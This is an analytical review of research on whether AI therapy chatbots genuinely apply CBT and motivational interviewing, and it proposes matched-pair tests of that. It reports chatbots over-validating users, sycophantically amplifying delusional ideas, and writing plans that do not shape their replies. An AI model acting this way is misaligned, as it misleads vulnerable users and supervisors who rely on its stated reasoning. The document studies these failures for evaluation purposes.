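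An automated judge then made blind comparisons between each trained model and its original on 142 new client statements. Models trained against confrontation won only 38% to 40% of the comparisons on keeping to the goal, compared with the roughly 50% expected if training had no effect. They won less than half in all nine training runs. Two of the three models became better at respecting the client's position. One client says that he doesn't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over the evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The trained model replies, "That's a good point," and agrees that the total matters less than how he drinks.

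The effect also grew when Chen and colleagues allowed training to move one of the models further from its original version. That model then won 26% of the comparisons on keeping to the goal and 73% on respecting the client. This makes it fairly clear that the training caused the loss of persistence. It is less clear that punishing confrontation was the important part, because training the same model only on good replies, with no bad ones to avoid, reduced its persistence at least as much, to 35%. Human coders also found persistence hard to judge. Agreement among three of them was only 0.13, although the majority agreed with the judge in 76% of the comparisons that had a clear winner.

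Before the extra training, all three models had already been through ordinary instruction training, and when they failed, they mostly did so by confronting the client. They confronted the client in 24% to 60% of their replies and gave way in only 3% to 8.5%, which is evidence against the idea that models are generally too soft. Telling one of the models to roll with resistance worked better than training it. The instructed model won 81% of the comparisons on respecting the client, with no significant loss of persistence.

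### The case for interrupting

Prolonged exposure assumes that a trained clinician has assessed the client and is watching them. With a chatbot, usually neither is true. Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* that clinicians rely on tone of voice, facial expression, pacing and silence, none of which a text system receives. If a client stops typing while recounting a traumatic memory, they may be thinking or in serious trouble, and the chatbot can't see them to find out which.

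Overlooking a real emergency is also worse than spoiling an exposure exercise. If it is 1,000 times as bad, calming the client is the better choice whenever the chance of an emergency is above about one in 1,000. It is hard to rule out a chance that small from a few present-tense sentences about oncoming traffic that don't mention therapy. The three judges in the study by BN and colleagues had the whole rubric and still disagreed 71% of the time about whether a situation warranted a crisis response.

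This is a good reason for a chatbot not to offer prolonged exposure by itself, but a weaker one for starting the treatment and interrupting it at the peak, because the client then goes through the fear without the part that is supposed to help. If every session ended in slow breathing, the whole treatment would fail, and that failure should be weighed too. The protocol's own question also serves as a safety check. A client who answers with a number is still present and able to respond, and a chatbot can react to a worrying answer or to none at all. Gemini's instructions to the hostage are harder to defend, since earlier turns had established that the client was recounting a past event in therapy.

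A departure from the method can therefore be the right decision, but it may also be a habit that happens to suit the situation. If a model calmed the client because no clinician was present, it should let the exposure continue when told that a clinician is sitting beside the client. BN and colleagues didn't vary whether a clinician was present, so we can't tell from their results whether the models acted out of caution or habit.

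### Agreement where CBT calls for a challenge

In nearly every course of CBT, the therapist at some point has to question something the client believes. This is difficult for a model that validates by default. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* counted how often therapists and chatbots pointed out something positive in what the client was saying or doing. Therapists did so 0.8 times per interaction and chatbots 2.3 times, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The psychologists who rated sessions for Iftikhar and colleagues described the same tendency in older models as "over-validation". They thought the models reinforced users' unhealthy beliefs and behaviour instead of helping users work through them.

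A model can also validate a client instead of following the method, even when it endorses nothing harmful. In an annotated session from Huang and colleagues, a client says that Mark ignored them, which brought up something awful, and that they snapped. A CBT therapist would want to know what it brought up. Before it was trained on CBT ratings, the small model kept responding with warmth and reassurance and never explored the thought.

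*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows how far general-purpose chatbots can go in agreeing with users when nobody has told them to act as therapists. The researchers coded reflective summaries, which made up 36% of the chatbots' messages, as a sign of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. CBT and MI also use summaries, but the chatbots often expanded on the user's idea as they rephrased it, and 38% of their messages attributed grand significance to the user. The chatbots sometimes also dismissed evidence against the idea. Counting reflections would not distinguish these messages from the summaries that Padesky recommends.

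Experts differ on whether agreement is a fault. Of the 22 mental health professionals whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, one thought it helps because clients need validation after a difficult moment, while another objected that it "doesn't challenge thinking". Several said its value depends on timing. A therapist might agree first and challenge later, so a single validating reply is weak evidence that a model will never challenge the client.

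### Clients who resist

Clients who go along with everything rarely force a model to choose between being agreeable and following the method. For *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), Qin, Zhao and colleagues therefore built simulated clients who become defensive when the counsellor confirms one of their negative expectations. Nineteen counsellor models each talked to the same 30 clients. An automated judge gave its highest scores on most measures to general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, ahead of models trained for counselling. But with resistant clients, the general-purpose models relied heavily on explaining things and asking for information. Qin and colleagues conclude that these models scored well by avoiding the resistance.

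Their other results make this conclusion less certain. They also measured how strongly each counsellor's reply depended on what the client had just said, giving more weight to surprising client turns:

responsiveness = sum of (w × m) / sum of w

Here m is positive when the counsellor's reply is more likely after that client turn than in general. The weight w is −log₂(probability of the client turn), so a turn that occurs half the time gets a weight of 1, and one that occurs one time in 16 gets 4. The formula doesn't measure whether the reply depends on the client turn in the way CBT prescribes. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15, the highest of all 19 models.

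Qin and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 used its responsiveness to defuse resistance instead of working with it, citing the fact that its clients resisted in only 26% of turns. But the share was even lower for one version of their own system, 23%, and they describe that as genuine engagement. The difference in strategies is better evidence for their view, but none of the conversations that CBT practitioners rated were by general-purpose models. Keeping a reluctant client talking without arguing might be avoidance in CBT, but it is part of the method in motivational interviewing.

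### Repairing a strained relationship

A client's resistance is often a reaction to something the therapist did. Psychotherapists call the resulting strain in the working relationship a rupture, and the client may show it by withdrawing or complaining. Lee and colleagues wrote 21 short conversations containing ruptures, based on the manual of a standard rating system. They asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 to identify each rupture and write the next reply.

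All three models put every rupture in the right one of six categories. The 22 experts chose the right category only 73% of the time, and those who knew the rating system did better than those who didn't. The task therefore tests knowledge of the manual's categories at least as much as sensitivity to clients. The experts rated the models' replies 2.99 out of 5 on average. Many said that the replies acknowledged the problem well but then stopped or hurried on to a solution. ChatGPT validated the client's defensive reaction in 10 of the 21 cases, and Gemini changed the task or goal in 11. The experts also favoured validation, but they described using it to start exploring what had gone wrong.

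This resembles the gap between small models' exam results and their conversation, but the models here were strong and recent. The low rating lacks a comparison because nobody rated the experts' own repairs. Each model also had to choose one strategy and write one reply, while the experts could describe several steps.

Chai and colleagues let repairs take several turns in their simulated CBT sessions. The simulated clients give no credit for warmth alone. After a serious rupture, the counsellor has to address the strain openly, for instance by asking what happened for the client or admitting its own part. Slowing down or sympathising with the client's problem isn't enough. Without the repair procedure, the average CTRS item score fell from 4.84 to 4.22, as rated by the same model that played the counsellor.

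Once a repair was complete, the counsellor usually returned to CBT. Clients objected 75 times to how the counsellor was doing an activity and 17 times to the activity itself. The counsellor replaced the technique in only seven of the 228 sessions and finished the planned work in 223. It mostly kept the method and changed its manner, as it did with Marcus, the client who was afraid of going to the cinema alone. Its ability to adjust to clients' objections and still finish the work shows that it could do more than comfort them or follow a plan.

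Twenty licensed therapists read a sample of these episodes and rated the realism of the counsellor's part in the repairs at a respectable average of 3.54 out of 5. But much of that performance is due to the program code around the model, so the result doesn't show that the same model would have stopped to repair the relationship if it had only been told to do CBT.

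## Whether a model's stated plan shapes its reply

Suppose a model is answering the client who thinks they looked weird at the party. It first writes the plan "No evidence yet. Use Socratic questioning," but then replies that most people were probably busy with their own evening and offers a tip for relaxing. The plan suits the client and CBT, but the reply ignores it. A model could also make a bad plan, such as challenging a belief the client has never expressed, and follow it perfectly.

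If a stated plan guides a model, the client's state shapes the plan and the plan shapes the reply. A model can fail at either step. *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which studies emotional support conversations rather than therapy, shows why developers should treat the two failures separately. If the rejected example in preference training has the right strategy but clumsy wording, training also makes the right strategy less likely. Models trained on such pairs relied more heavily on a few strategies than models trained on pairs in which the rejected strategy was also wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained one model to choose the strategy and another to write the reply.

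### Rewarding replies that match the plan

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MOCC-R1*, used one model to write both the plan and the reply. They collected 482 recorded counselling sessions, about 203 hours of video, led by 154 counsellors with verified credentials. Some clients were real, and counsellors, students or conference participants played the others. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, receives the transcript so far and matching video frames. It then writes a description of the client's state, a general principle such as facilitating insight, a specific planned action, and the reply. The researchers rewarded the model for keeping this chain intact.

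The recordings don't show what the counsellors were thinking, so a language model reconstructed plans for the training data. It first described the client's state without seeing the counsellor's reply, then used the reply to infer a principle and an action that would explain it. The model being trained therefore learned from plausible explanations of what counsellors said, which may differ from their actual reasons.

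During reinforcement learning, an automated judge gave each output two scores, each 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. Plan coherence measures how well the description of the client fits the conversation and how well the plan follows from that description. Plan execution measures how well the reply carries out the plan.

consistency = the lower of plan coherence and plan execution

reward = reply quality × (0.5 + 0.5 × consistency)

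If a reply ignores a suitable plan, its consistency score is 0, whereas averaging the two scores would have given 0.5. The reply then earns half the reward it would have earned with a matching plan. Reply quality depends mostly on how similar the reply is to the real counsellor's. The CTRS-based reward in TherapyGym, by contrast, had no term for a plan.

GPT-5.5 rated the results on new conversations. The table shows how often it gave at least 0.6.

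| | Rewarded for reply quality only | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fits the client | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Reply carries out the plan | 59.9% | 89.0% |
| Both | 56.7% | 88.2% |

With a consistency reward added to training, the share of inconsistent outputs fell from 43% to 12%. Without the reward, the reply failed to carry out the plan far more often than the plan failed to fit the client. A clinical psychologist and two graduate students also compared 300 pairs of outputs from the models trained with and without the reward. They found the model trained with the reward more consistent in 76% of pairs and less consistent in 12%, and they usually found it more helpful.

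A reply can follow the model's plan and still be a poor choice. In one session, a client says she plans to go out only twice a week but usually goes when people invite her. She denies that alcohol causes problems at work or in her social life. The model rewarded only for quality planned to ask whether substance use had caused medical problems, but then asked about smoking. The consistency-trained model planned to reflect that she had no social problems, and did so. The human counsellor asked whether she had given up any important activities because of alcohol, which could have uncovered a problem she hadn't mentioned. Reflecting what the client has said is an easy plan to carry out, and the consistency reward gives a model some incentive to choose easy plans.

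### Good replies with irrelevant plans

Zheng and colleagues also found that, under ordinary training, the plan didn't support about 40% of high-quality replies, either because it didn't fit the conversation or because the reply did something else. The figure was almost the same whether the model had only imitated examples or had also practised with the quality reward. The consistency reward reduced it to 11%.

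Suppose a model plans to explain nicotine patches to the smoker who is torn about quitting, but instead reflects both sides of what the smoker said. The reply is good motivational interviewing even though it departs from the plan. The model may have chosen it because the smoker is torn, as the method requires, through computation that the plan doesn't describe. Or the model may habitually reflect what clients say, whatever their state, and this happens to suit the smoker. We can't tell from the plan which explanation is right.

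A plan that doesn't affect the reply therefore isn't evidence against functional adherence, but it makes plans in general less useful as evidence for it. It could also mislead a clinic that supervises a chatbot by reading its plans. A supervisor might correct the plan about nicotine patches and assume the problem was fixed, although the plan had no effect on what the chatbot told the smoker.

A plan that matches the reply is better evidence that the plan shaped the reply, but the match could have another cause. Zheng and colleagues caution that their score measures only whether the texts correspond, not whether the plan caused the reply. The smoker's remark could prompt both a plan to reflect ambivalence and the reflection itself, and the model might have written the same reflection without a plan. Training for consistency could even teach a model to predict its reply and describe it in advance.

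### Whether written reasoning improves therapy

Comparing models that write a plan with models that don't can help show whether the plan contributes anything to the reply. *The Thinking Therapist* (Tahir, 2025) makes this comparison for acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT that tries to change how people relate to difficult thoughts instead of getting rid of them. Tahir used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, in three forms: as released, trained to imitate 50 synthetic therapy transcripts, and given preference training on the same material. Each form had one version that wrote out its reasoning before replying and one that didn't.

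All six versions talked to the same 150 simulated clients, for a total of 900 sessions of 25 turns each. The clients saw only the replies. An automated judge, fine-tuned on human ratings, then scored fidelity to the therapy.

| Training | Fidelity without written reasoning | Fidelity with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 26.3 | 26.9 |
| Imitation | 22.1 | 24.8 |
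| Preference training | 29.5 | 29.6 |

Written reasoning raised the model's score by 2.68 points after imitation training, a little under half a standard deviation, but made no significant difference otherwise. Imitation training had made the model worse, and the reasoning recovered only part of that loss. For the released model, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.9, so a small benefit remains possible.

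Tahir suggests that reasoning helps a model that has learned only by imitation, but may make a better-trained one lecture when it should listen. He adds that a model with 3 billion parameters may have little capacity to spare for planning, so larger models could benefit more. Some of his subgroup results fit the lecturing explanation. With grieving clients, reasoning lowered the preference-trained model's fidelity by about 5 points, although he treats these comparisons as exploratory.

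The experiment measures whether reasoning improves therapy on average, which is different from whether it determines the reply. A plan could change every reply without changing the average score if it improved half the replies and worsened the other half. The gain after imitation training is also hard to attribute to the plans themselves, because only that version had trained on transcripts containing reasoning.

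### When an answer depends on the written reasoning

Researchers outside therapy have tested whether a model's answer depends on the text it writes first by editing that text and checking whether the answer changes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) chose tasks in which the intermediate text implies exactly one correct answer. In one, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking several statements true or false and then adding up the points. The researchers changed some of the marks, left the student's answer alone, and asked for the grade again. A model that was using the marks should have changed the grade to match.

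The 12 models tested often failed to do so. On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts matched their own checklists 72% of the time on average, but matched both the original and edited checklists only 49% of the time. The drop was about as large on two of the other three tasks. Larger models didn't reliably do better. When predicting what a computer program would output, the largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it could work out the result from the program without its written steps.

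The edits had less effect when the models could find the answer without the intermediate text. This is a concern for therapy because a model can easily write a kind reply to a distressed person without a plan. Stronger instructions to use the intermediate text helped only a little, while preference training helped substantially. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed its marks to an outside program that calculated the grade. Therapy has no such program, because the instruction "use Socratic questioning" doesn't imply one correct sentence.

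Written reasoning can strongly affect a model's answer on other tasks. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested two small models on puzzles that required following two to six invented facts in a row, such as who is related to whom. The models wrote down the name they reached at each step. When the researchers replaced one of these names, the better model changed its final answer to the one implied by the new name 88% of the time.

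They then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that name with activity recorded when it wrote the other name. This changed the answer as predicted 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they inserted the same activity at a random position. The model evidently used most of the steps it wrote. Editing the text gave a higher figure, perhaps because the model can notice and react to the altered text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore recommend treating results from text edits as upper limits. The smaller model used its steps only 55% of the time, and only 30% of the time on the longest puzzles.

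*Ceiling of a Task*, a theoretical paper (2026), helps to reconcile these results. It argues that if someone replaces a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, its accuracy falls to whatever is achievable without the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning therefore reduces accuracy a lot on a task that needs several steps, but only a little on one that doesn't. Saying something sympathetic probably needs no intermediate steps. Deciding whether a client has given enough evidence to be asked for a conclusion might need several, so a plan could matter for one turn in a session but not for the next.

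### Swapping the plan

Replacing a model's counselling plan would better test whether the plan shapes the reply than checking whether the two match. A researcher stops the conversation just before the model replies and saves the plan it has written. The researcher then swaps in a different plan, leaves the conversation unchanged, and has the model write the reply again. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a general version for AI agents, in which a contradictory thought replaces one step of the reasoning and the agent regenerates every later step.

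With the smoker, the original plan might be to reflect both sides of their ambivalence, and the replacement might be to ask what they have tried before. If the model asks a question in 80 of 100 conversations with the plan to ask, but in only 25 of 100 with the plan to reflect, the plan strongly affects the reply. If the figures are 80 and 78, it has almost no effect. Deleting the plan shows how the model replies without one, and repeating the original plan shows how much replies vary by chance.

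Both plans should be reasonable for the client, because a model that ignored an unsuitable plan would show better judgement than one that followed it. The test also checks only whether the reply follows the plan, so a model could pass it while writing the same plan for every client.

The closest thing to this test in counselling comes from *MIThinker* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's thoughts during motivational interviewing. These thoughts cover the client's beliefs, wishes, intentions, emotions and trust, and which of eight strategies to use next. A larger model then receives these thoughts and writes the reply. At 258 points in real counselling demonstrations, the researchers checked how often the model's reply used the same strategy as the human counsellor's.

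| What GPT-4o had before replying | Replies that matched the counsellor's strategy |
|---|---|
| No plan | 25% |
| Its own step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| A plan from the trained small model | 44% |
| A plan rebuilt from the counsellor's actual reply | 91% |

The conversation and the model writing the reply were the same in the last two rows, so exchanging the plan must have changed the strategy in about half of the replies. Llama 3 70B gave almost identical results. The plan clearly shaped the reply in these systems.

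The result is weaker evidence about plans that a model writes for itself, because the prompt told GPT-4o to follow the plan it received. The rebuilt plans could also contain much of the counsellor's reply, since a language model wrote them knowing what the counsellor had said, then revised many of them until they led to replies closer to the counsellor's. The plans averaged about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), while the counsellors' replies averaged fewer than 30. None of the conditions used a deliberately unsuitable plan. No published counselling study seems to have replaced a model's own plan with a conflicting one, although such a test would cost little.

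The 91% does suggest that GPT-4o could carry out a strategy once it had a good plan, and that choosing the strategy was harder. Mistral also had trouble choosing in the study by Sinha and colleagues, where reviewers often preferred a reply it had written and rejected. In the work by Zheng and colleagues, however, carrying out the plan was the weaker step. Their model was much smaller than GPT-4o, and its original reward favoured replies that resembled the human counsellor's, whether or not they matched the plan, so the reward did little to encourage the model to use the plan.

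A plan's content may also matter more than its presence. In full sessions with 190 simulated clients, GPT-4o drew out motivation to change in 31.5% of cases without reasoning, 33.2% with general step-by-step reasoning, and 46.8% with plans from the model trained for motivational interviewing. This fits Tahir's finding that simply asking the released model to reason made no clear difference.

Developers can also make the reply depend more on the plan than it does when a model only chooses a strategy before writing. In *CCDWIKI* (2026), a CBT system, one component keeps an account of the client's problems across sessions and selects a belief or pattern to address, a therapeutic aim and a CBT technique. A separate language model then puts that decision into words, without having to work it out again from the full history. Testers could easily swap in a different plan, because the plan is already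 a separate input. But any functional adherence the test revealed would belong to the system as a whole, as in Chai's simulated sessions, where program code starts repairs.

### Evidence from inside models

A model's internal activity could show whether it represents a therapeutic method at all, which is the most demanding sense in which it might "genuinely" do therapy. The nearest evidence comes from Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026). *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* examines three ingredients of an empathic reply in three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: acknowledging emotion, interpreting the person's situation and exploring it further.

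For each ingredient, they recorded the model's internal activity on 100 replies that contained it and 100 that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's activity, which they then added while the model was writing:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

Adding the exploration direction to Llama 3.1 8B raised its average exploration score from 0.15 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 2. Each of the other directions also raised the corresponding score in all three models. These models therefore contain something that affects how much a reply explores or interprets, and researchers can alter it without changing the prompt.

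The ingredients didn't vary independently, however. More exploration came with less acknowledgment of emotion in all three models, and the directions for exploring and interpreting partly opposed each other. A therapist would want to choose between these moves according to the client's state, but the study didn't examine what makes a model choose one over another. Another limitation is that Ha and colleagues used automated scoring without human ratings. They interpret the exploration result as control over what the scoring program detects, not as proof of deeper exploration.

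Telling Llama that it was a psychotherapist, rather than a person, changed its exploration score by only −0.01 and lowered its interpretation score by 0.27. Across ten such role descriptions, the three empathy directions accounted for only about 3% of the change in the models' internal activity, so a role evidently affects a model mostly in other ways. But a one-line role gives much less detail than a description of a therapeutic method, and a fuller prompt might have a different effect.

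*From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) steers a model towards supportive replies and away from dismissive ones, but that tone suits nearly any therapy. Few studies, if any, seem to have located a strategy such as guided discovery inside a model, or the conditions for using it. Researchers could adapt the method that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used on their puzzles. They could record a model's activity when the client at the party has described what people said, and insert it into a conversation where the client has described nothing. If the model then stopped asking for evidence and began to summarise, they would have found part of what determines which of the two it does.

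## What a convincing behavioural test would look like

Few researchers can record the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but anyone can change what a client says and see whether the model's reply changes. If the model follows a therapeutic method, its reply should change in the way the method prescribes.

Psychotherapy researchers had this idea long before people used language models for therapy. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, contrast responsive behaviour with "ballistic" action, which follows its original course whatever happens along the way. They thought no psychotherapy is entirely ballistic. Their closest example was a human form of surface imitation, in which novice therapists "blurt out phrases suggested by supervisors or treatment manuals" with little regard for the client's current state.

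Responding to the client is not enough either. Stiles and colleagues point out that a courtroom cross-examiner also responds closely to the other person. A therapist's responses have to suit the treatment. Touching a client in emotional pain, for example, is appropriate in some treatments and a technical error in others, so researchers have to decide in advance which reply a particular method calls for.

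### Matched pairs of conversations

A matched pair is two versions of the same conversation that differ only in whether the method calls for a certain move. For the client who felt weird at the party, the move could be asking for evidence. In one version, the client has talked for a few minutes about finding a parking space and choosing what to wear. In the other, the client has spent those minutes describing who was there and what they said. A therapist following CBT should ask for evidence in the first version, but in the second should summarise instead of asking. The talk about parking keeps the two versions equally long, so a model can't pass by asking questions in short conversations and summarising in long ones.

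Pairs for motivational interviewing (MI) can be even more similar. A smoker might say, "My daughter asked me to quit, and I can't stop thinking about it," or "My daughter asked me to quit, and I wish she'd drop it." An MI counsellor would invite the smoker to say more about the recurring thought but not about the wish, because that would encourage the smoker to argue for smoking. In prolonged exposure, the client could say that the crash was their fault either while reliving it or after the exercise has ended. The therapist should discuss what that belief means only after the exercise.

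Some pairs should contain misleading words, so that a keyword program like ELIZA would get them wrong. If a client says "I have plenty of proof that I looked weird" but gives no details, the right response is still a question about evidence. A client who has described three conversations has already provided evidence, even without using a word like "proof".

The system prompt should name the method without stating the rule being tested. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and several other models as counsellors for resistant simulated clients. The prompt told them to look for signs of resistance and respond appropriately, for example by slowing down or validating the client's emotions. This is reasonable for testing how well models can handle resistance. But a model that slowed down may only have been following the prompt, so the result can't show whether it would have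 slowed down because the method requires it.

Raters then label each reply by what it does rather than how it is worded, as Baldo and colleagues did with their ten moves. The raters shouldn't know which replies the researchers expect.

### The contingency measure

The result for each move is a single number:

contingency = P(move when called for) − P(move when ruled out)

A model scores 1 if it always makes the move when the method calls for it and never when the method rules it out. It scores 0 if the client's state has no effect on how often it makes the move. A negative score means the model makes the move more often when the method rules it out than when the method calls for it.

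Suppose researchers write 100 cases in which CBT calls for a question about evidence and 100 in which CBT rules one out. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Asks when CBT calls for it | Asks when CBT rules it out | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Follower | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 |

When CBT calls for asking a client for evidence, a model that only imitates the method's vocabulary asks more often than a model that follows the method. The imitator would therefore score higher on a test made up only of such cases. Testing both models on cases where CBT rules the question out shows that the imitator asks almost every client for evidence.

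With n cases of each kind, the approximate 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

where p and q are the two probabilities. For the follower, this is 1.96 × √(0.0016 + 0.0009), or about 0.10. The imitator's margin is 0.09. The follower's contingency is therefore probably between 0.60 and 0.80 and the imitator's between −0.04 and 0.14, so 100 cases of each kind are easily enough to tell them apart. The calculation assumes 100 different cases. Running one case 100 times would show only how the model handles that case.

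Researchers should publish both probabilities as well as the difference, because the difference is 0 both for a model that never makes the move and for one that always makes it. The models that Baldo and colleagues tested hardly ever started an exercise, so they would probably score close to 0 for that move. They would need a different remedy from a model that started exercises with everybody.

Contingency is stricter than the responsiveness score that Qin and colleagues used, which goes up when a reply depends on the client's last turn in any way. Contingency is also scored separately for each rule. A model could score 0.70 for asking for evidence and 0.10 for responding to change talk, and reporting only the average of 0.40 would hide the difference.

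Before relying on the measure, researchers should check that models they know to be failing score badly on it. Chen and colleagues have already written prompts for two failing counsellors, one who gives in to the client and one who confronts them. If either scored well on pairs about resistance, the pairs would be faulty.

### Research on therapist responsiveness

Researchers have looked for similar patterns in human therapists. *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015), a review, found 58 studies that did more than mention responsiveness. In one, by Hardy and colleagues, both CBT and psychodynamic-interpersonal therapists worked more with emotion when clients were over-involved in their relationships. Only the CBT therapists also used more cognitive and behavioural techniques with under-involved clients, so how therapists adjusted to the client depended partly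 on their method. In another, by Despland and colleagues, psychodynamic therapists offered more interpretations to clients with mature psychological defences and more support to clients with immature ones. Therapists who adjusted better tended to have a better working alliance with their clients.

Goates-Jones, however, found that therapists did not respond differently when clients told their stories with a focus on inner experience rather than outside events. Instead, the therapists influenced the clients, who focused more on inner experience after open questions and reflections.

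These studies compare different clients, or different moments with one client, so something else may have caused the therapist to change course. A researcher can copy a conversation with a language model and change one remark, but can't give a human therapist the same client twice with one remark changed and no memory of the first meeting. The evidence about models could therefore be much better than the evidence about people.

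Elkin and colleagues tried to rate responsiveness directly. Observers scored particular behaviours, such as responding to feelings the client had expressed, in five-minute segments, and also rated whole sessions. The overall ratings predicted clients' early engagement with therapy, but the ratings of particular helpful behaviours did not. Kramer and Stiles object that overall ratings already include the rater's opinion that the therapist did the right thing. Measuring contingency avoids this problem because researchers fix the client's state first and raters record only whether the move occurred.

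MI suits this kind of test particularly well. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009) reports that the first written model of the method focused on "responding differentially to client speech" within an empathic style. Researchers could calculate contingency from ordinary transcripts coded with the sequential system by Martin, Moyers and colleagues, although those transcripts would lack matched pairs.

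Developers have also built systems that work out the client's state before replying. *CAMI* (Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2025), which preceded MIThinker, had a model judge whether a simulated client was not yet considering change, weighing it up or ready to prepare for it. GPT-4o judged this correctly 93% of the time. The model then chose an MI strategy and searched a tree of topics, such as health, money and family, for one that motivated the client. It went deeper into a topic when the client responded well and backed out when the client lost interest.

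| Version of the GPT-4o counsellor | Sessions that drew out motivation to change |
|---|---|
| General MI instructions | 31.5% |
| Chooses a strategy first | 37.9% |
| Also judges the client's state | 38.4% |
| Also searches for the client's topic | 53.1% |

The result rose from 37.9% to 38.4% when the counsellor judged the client's state, a gain of one session out of the 190 run for each version, though Yang and colleagues conclude that this step significantly improved the counselling. The step also gained one session with Llama 3.1. Knowing the client's state almost perfectly hardly affected the result, whereas following the client's reactions to each topic helped a great deal. Some of that gain may come from the tree, which suggested topics the other versions rarely raised. A matched-pair test would show whether judging the state changed the counsellor's moves at all.

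### Removing the vocabulary and the name

To test contingency, researchers must choose a particular rule. A broader test is whether a therapy remains recognisable without its vocabulary. One model could hold sessions with the same clients under instructions to do CBT, to do MI, or simply to be supportive. An editor would then replace the method's terms with plain words, so that "What automatic thought did you have?" became "What went through your mind?" Therapists who didn't know the instructions would read the edited transcripts and say which of the three the model had been given. They would be right a third of the time by guessing.

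If a model only imitates the vocabulary, raters should identify the therapy well from the original transcripts but be right only about a third of the time on the edited ones. If it follows the methods, raters should still recognise CBT by the way the therapist collects evidence before asking for a conclusion, and MI by what the therapist does with the client's arguments for change. Padesky's CBT question "How do you know you looked weird?", for example, contains no technical term to remove. The raters should also read edited human sessions, since earlier studies found that observers could tell some human therapies apart, but not always by their labels.

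A model that used the same CBT routine with every client would also pass this test, because the raters would recognise CBT even when the routine suited the client badly. Removing the vocabulary therefore detects only the crudest imitation, and researchers would still need matched pairs to detect a fixed routine.

Rating scales specific to each therapy could supplement the raters' guesses. *PsychEval* (2026), a benchmark covering several therapies, separates general counselling skills from skills specific to one therapy. When a model switches from CBT to MI, its score on a CBT scale should fall and its score on an MI scale should rise. If both scores stayed high, the model would probably be showing general counselling skills, or the scales would be measuring those rather than skills specific to each therapy.

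Researchers can also instruct the model without naming CBT, describing in ordinary language what the therapist does and why: find out what the person has seen and heard, summarise it in the person's own words, and only then ask how it fits with what they believe. A model that follows the method would behave much as it did when the instructions named CBT, while an imitator that depends on the name would return to its default style because it has no instruction to sound like a CBT therapist.

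A description of the procedure also gives the model more guidance than the name does, so the results need careful reading. A model that did well only with the description could evidently carry out the procedure but hadn't connected it with the term "CBT". For a developer, this is a minor problem and easy to fix. Doing well only with the name would be more worrying. A capable model might also recognise CBT from the description, so this check can't rule out the influence of text about CBT in its training data.

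### Teaching an invented protocol

Researchers can invent a therapeutic protocol for the test, so that the model can't have learned it from training data. The protocol needs its own phrases, so that the model has something to imitate, and a rule about when to use them.

Such a protocol might have the therapist ask the client to name an object in the place where the problem happened. If somebody did something to the client, the therapist asks what was going on around the object a minute earlier. If the client did something to somebody else, the therapist asks what was going on a minute later. The protocol has no therapeutic value, so researchers should use it only with simulated clients.

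In the matched pair, one client says, "My boss shouted at me in the kitchen," and the other says, "I shouted at my boss in the kitchen." Both name the kettle as the object. A follower would ask the first client about the minute before the shouting and the second about the minute after. An imitator would talk about the kettle with both clients, but would ask them about the same minute or ask each about both minutes. The contingency formula applies unchanged.

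The researchers should also ask the model to explain the rule. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models can define other concepts correctly and still fail to apply them, and the test would show whether this also happens with the rule in conversation. The researchers should write the protocol after the model's training has ended and keep it off the internet.

The invented protocol is most informative alongside a test of CBT. If a model follows the rule about the kettle but asks every CBT client for evidence, it can follow conditional rules it has just read, so its trouble with CBT probably comes from what it learned about CBT in training. Putting CBT's conditions in the prompt might then help. A model that fails both tests may have general difficulty applying such rules during a conversation. A model that follows CBT well but fails the invented protocol would still have functional adherence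 to CBT, though developers couldn't assume that it would learn an unfamiliar therapy from a manual.

### Procedures that continue across sessions

CBT procedures often take more than one session, which makes them hard to imitate one reply at a time. Suppose a client believes that nobody at work wants to talk to them. In the first session, the therapist and client could agree that the client will eat in the canteen on three days, and the client could predict that nobody will sit with them. The client then comes back for a second session, which the researchers write in several versions:

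- Colleagues joined the client on two of the three days.
- Nobody joined the client.
- The client never went to the canteen.

A model that follows the method would compare the result of the homework with the client's prediction. If nobody came, as the client had predicted, the model would take that seriously, since Young and Beck remind therapists that the client is sometimes right. If the client never went, it would find out why. A model that only imitates the vocabulary might ask how the homework went, praise the client's effort and assign a new exercise, whatever the answer.

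The researchers shouldn't tell the model to propose the experiment, because the test is partly whether it does so unprompted. But they should give it the transcript of the first session. Otherwise, a model that had lost access to the earlier conversation would look like an imitator even if it was following the method.

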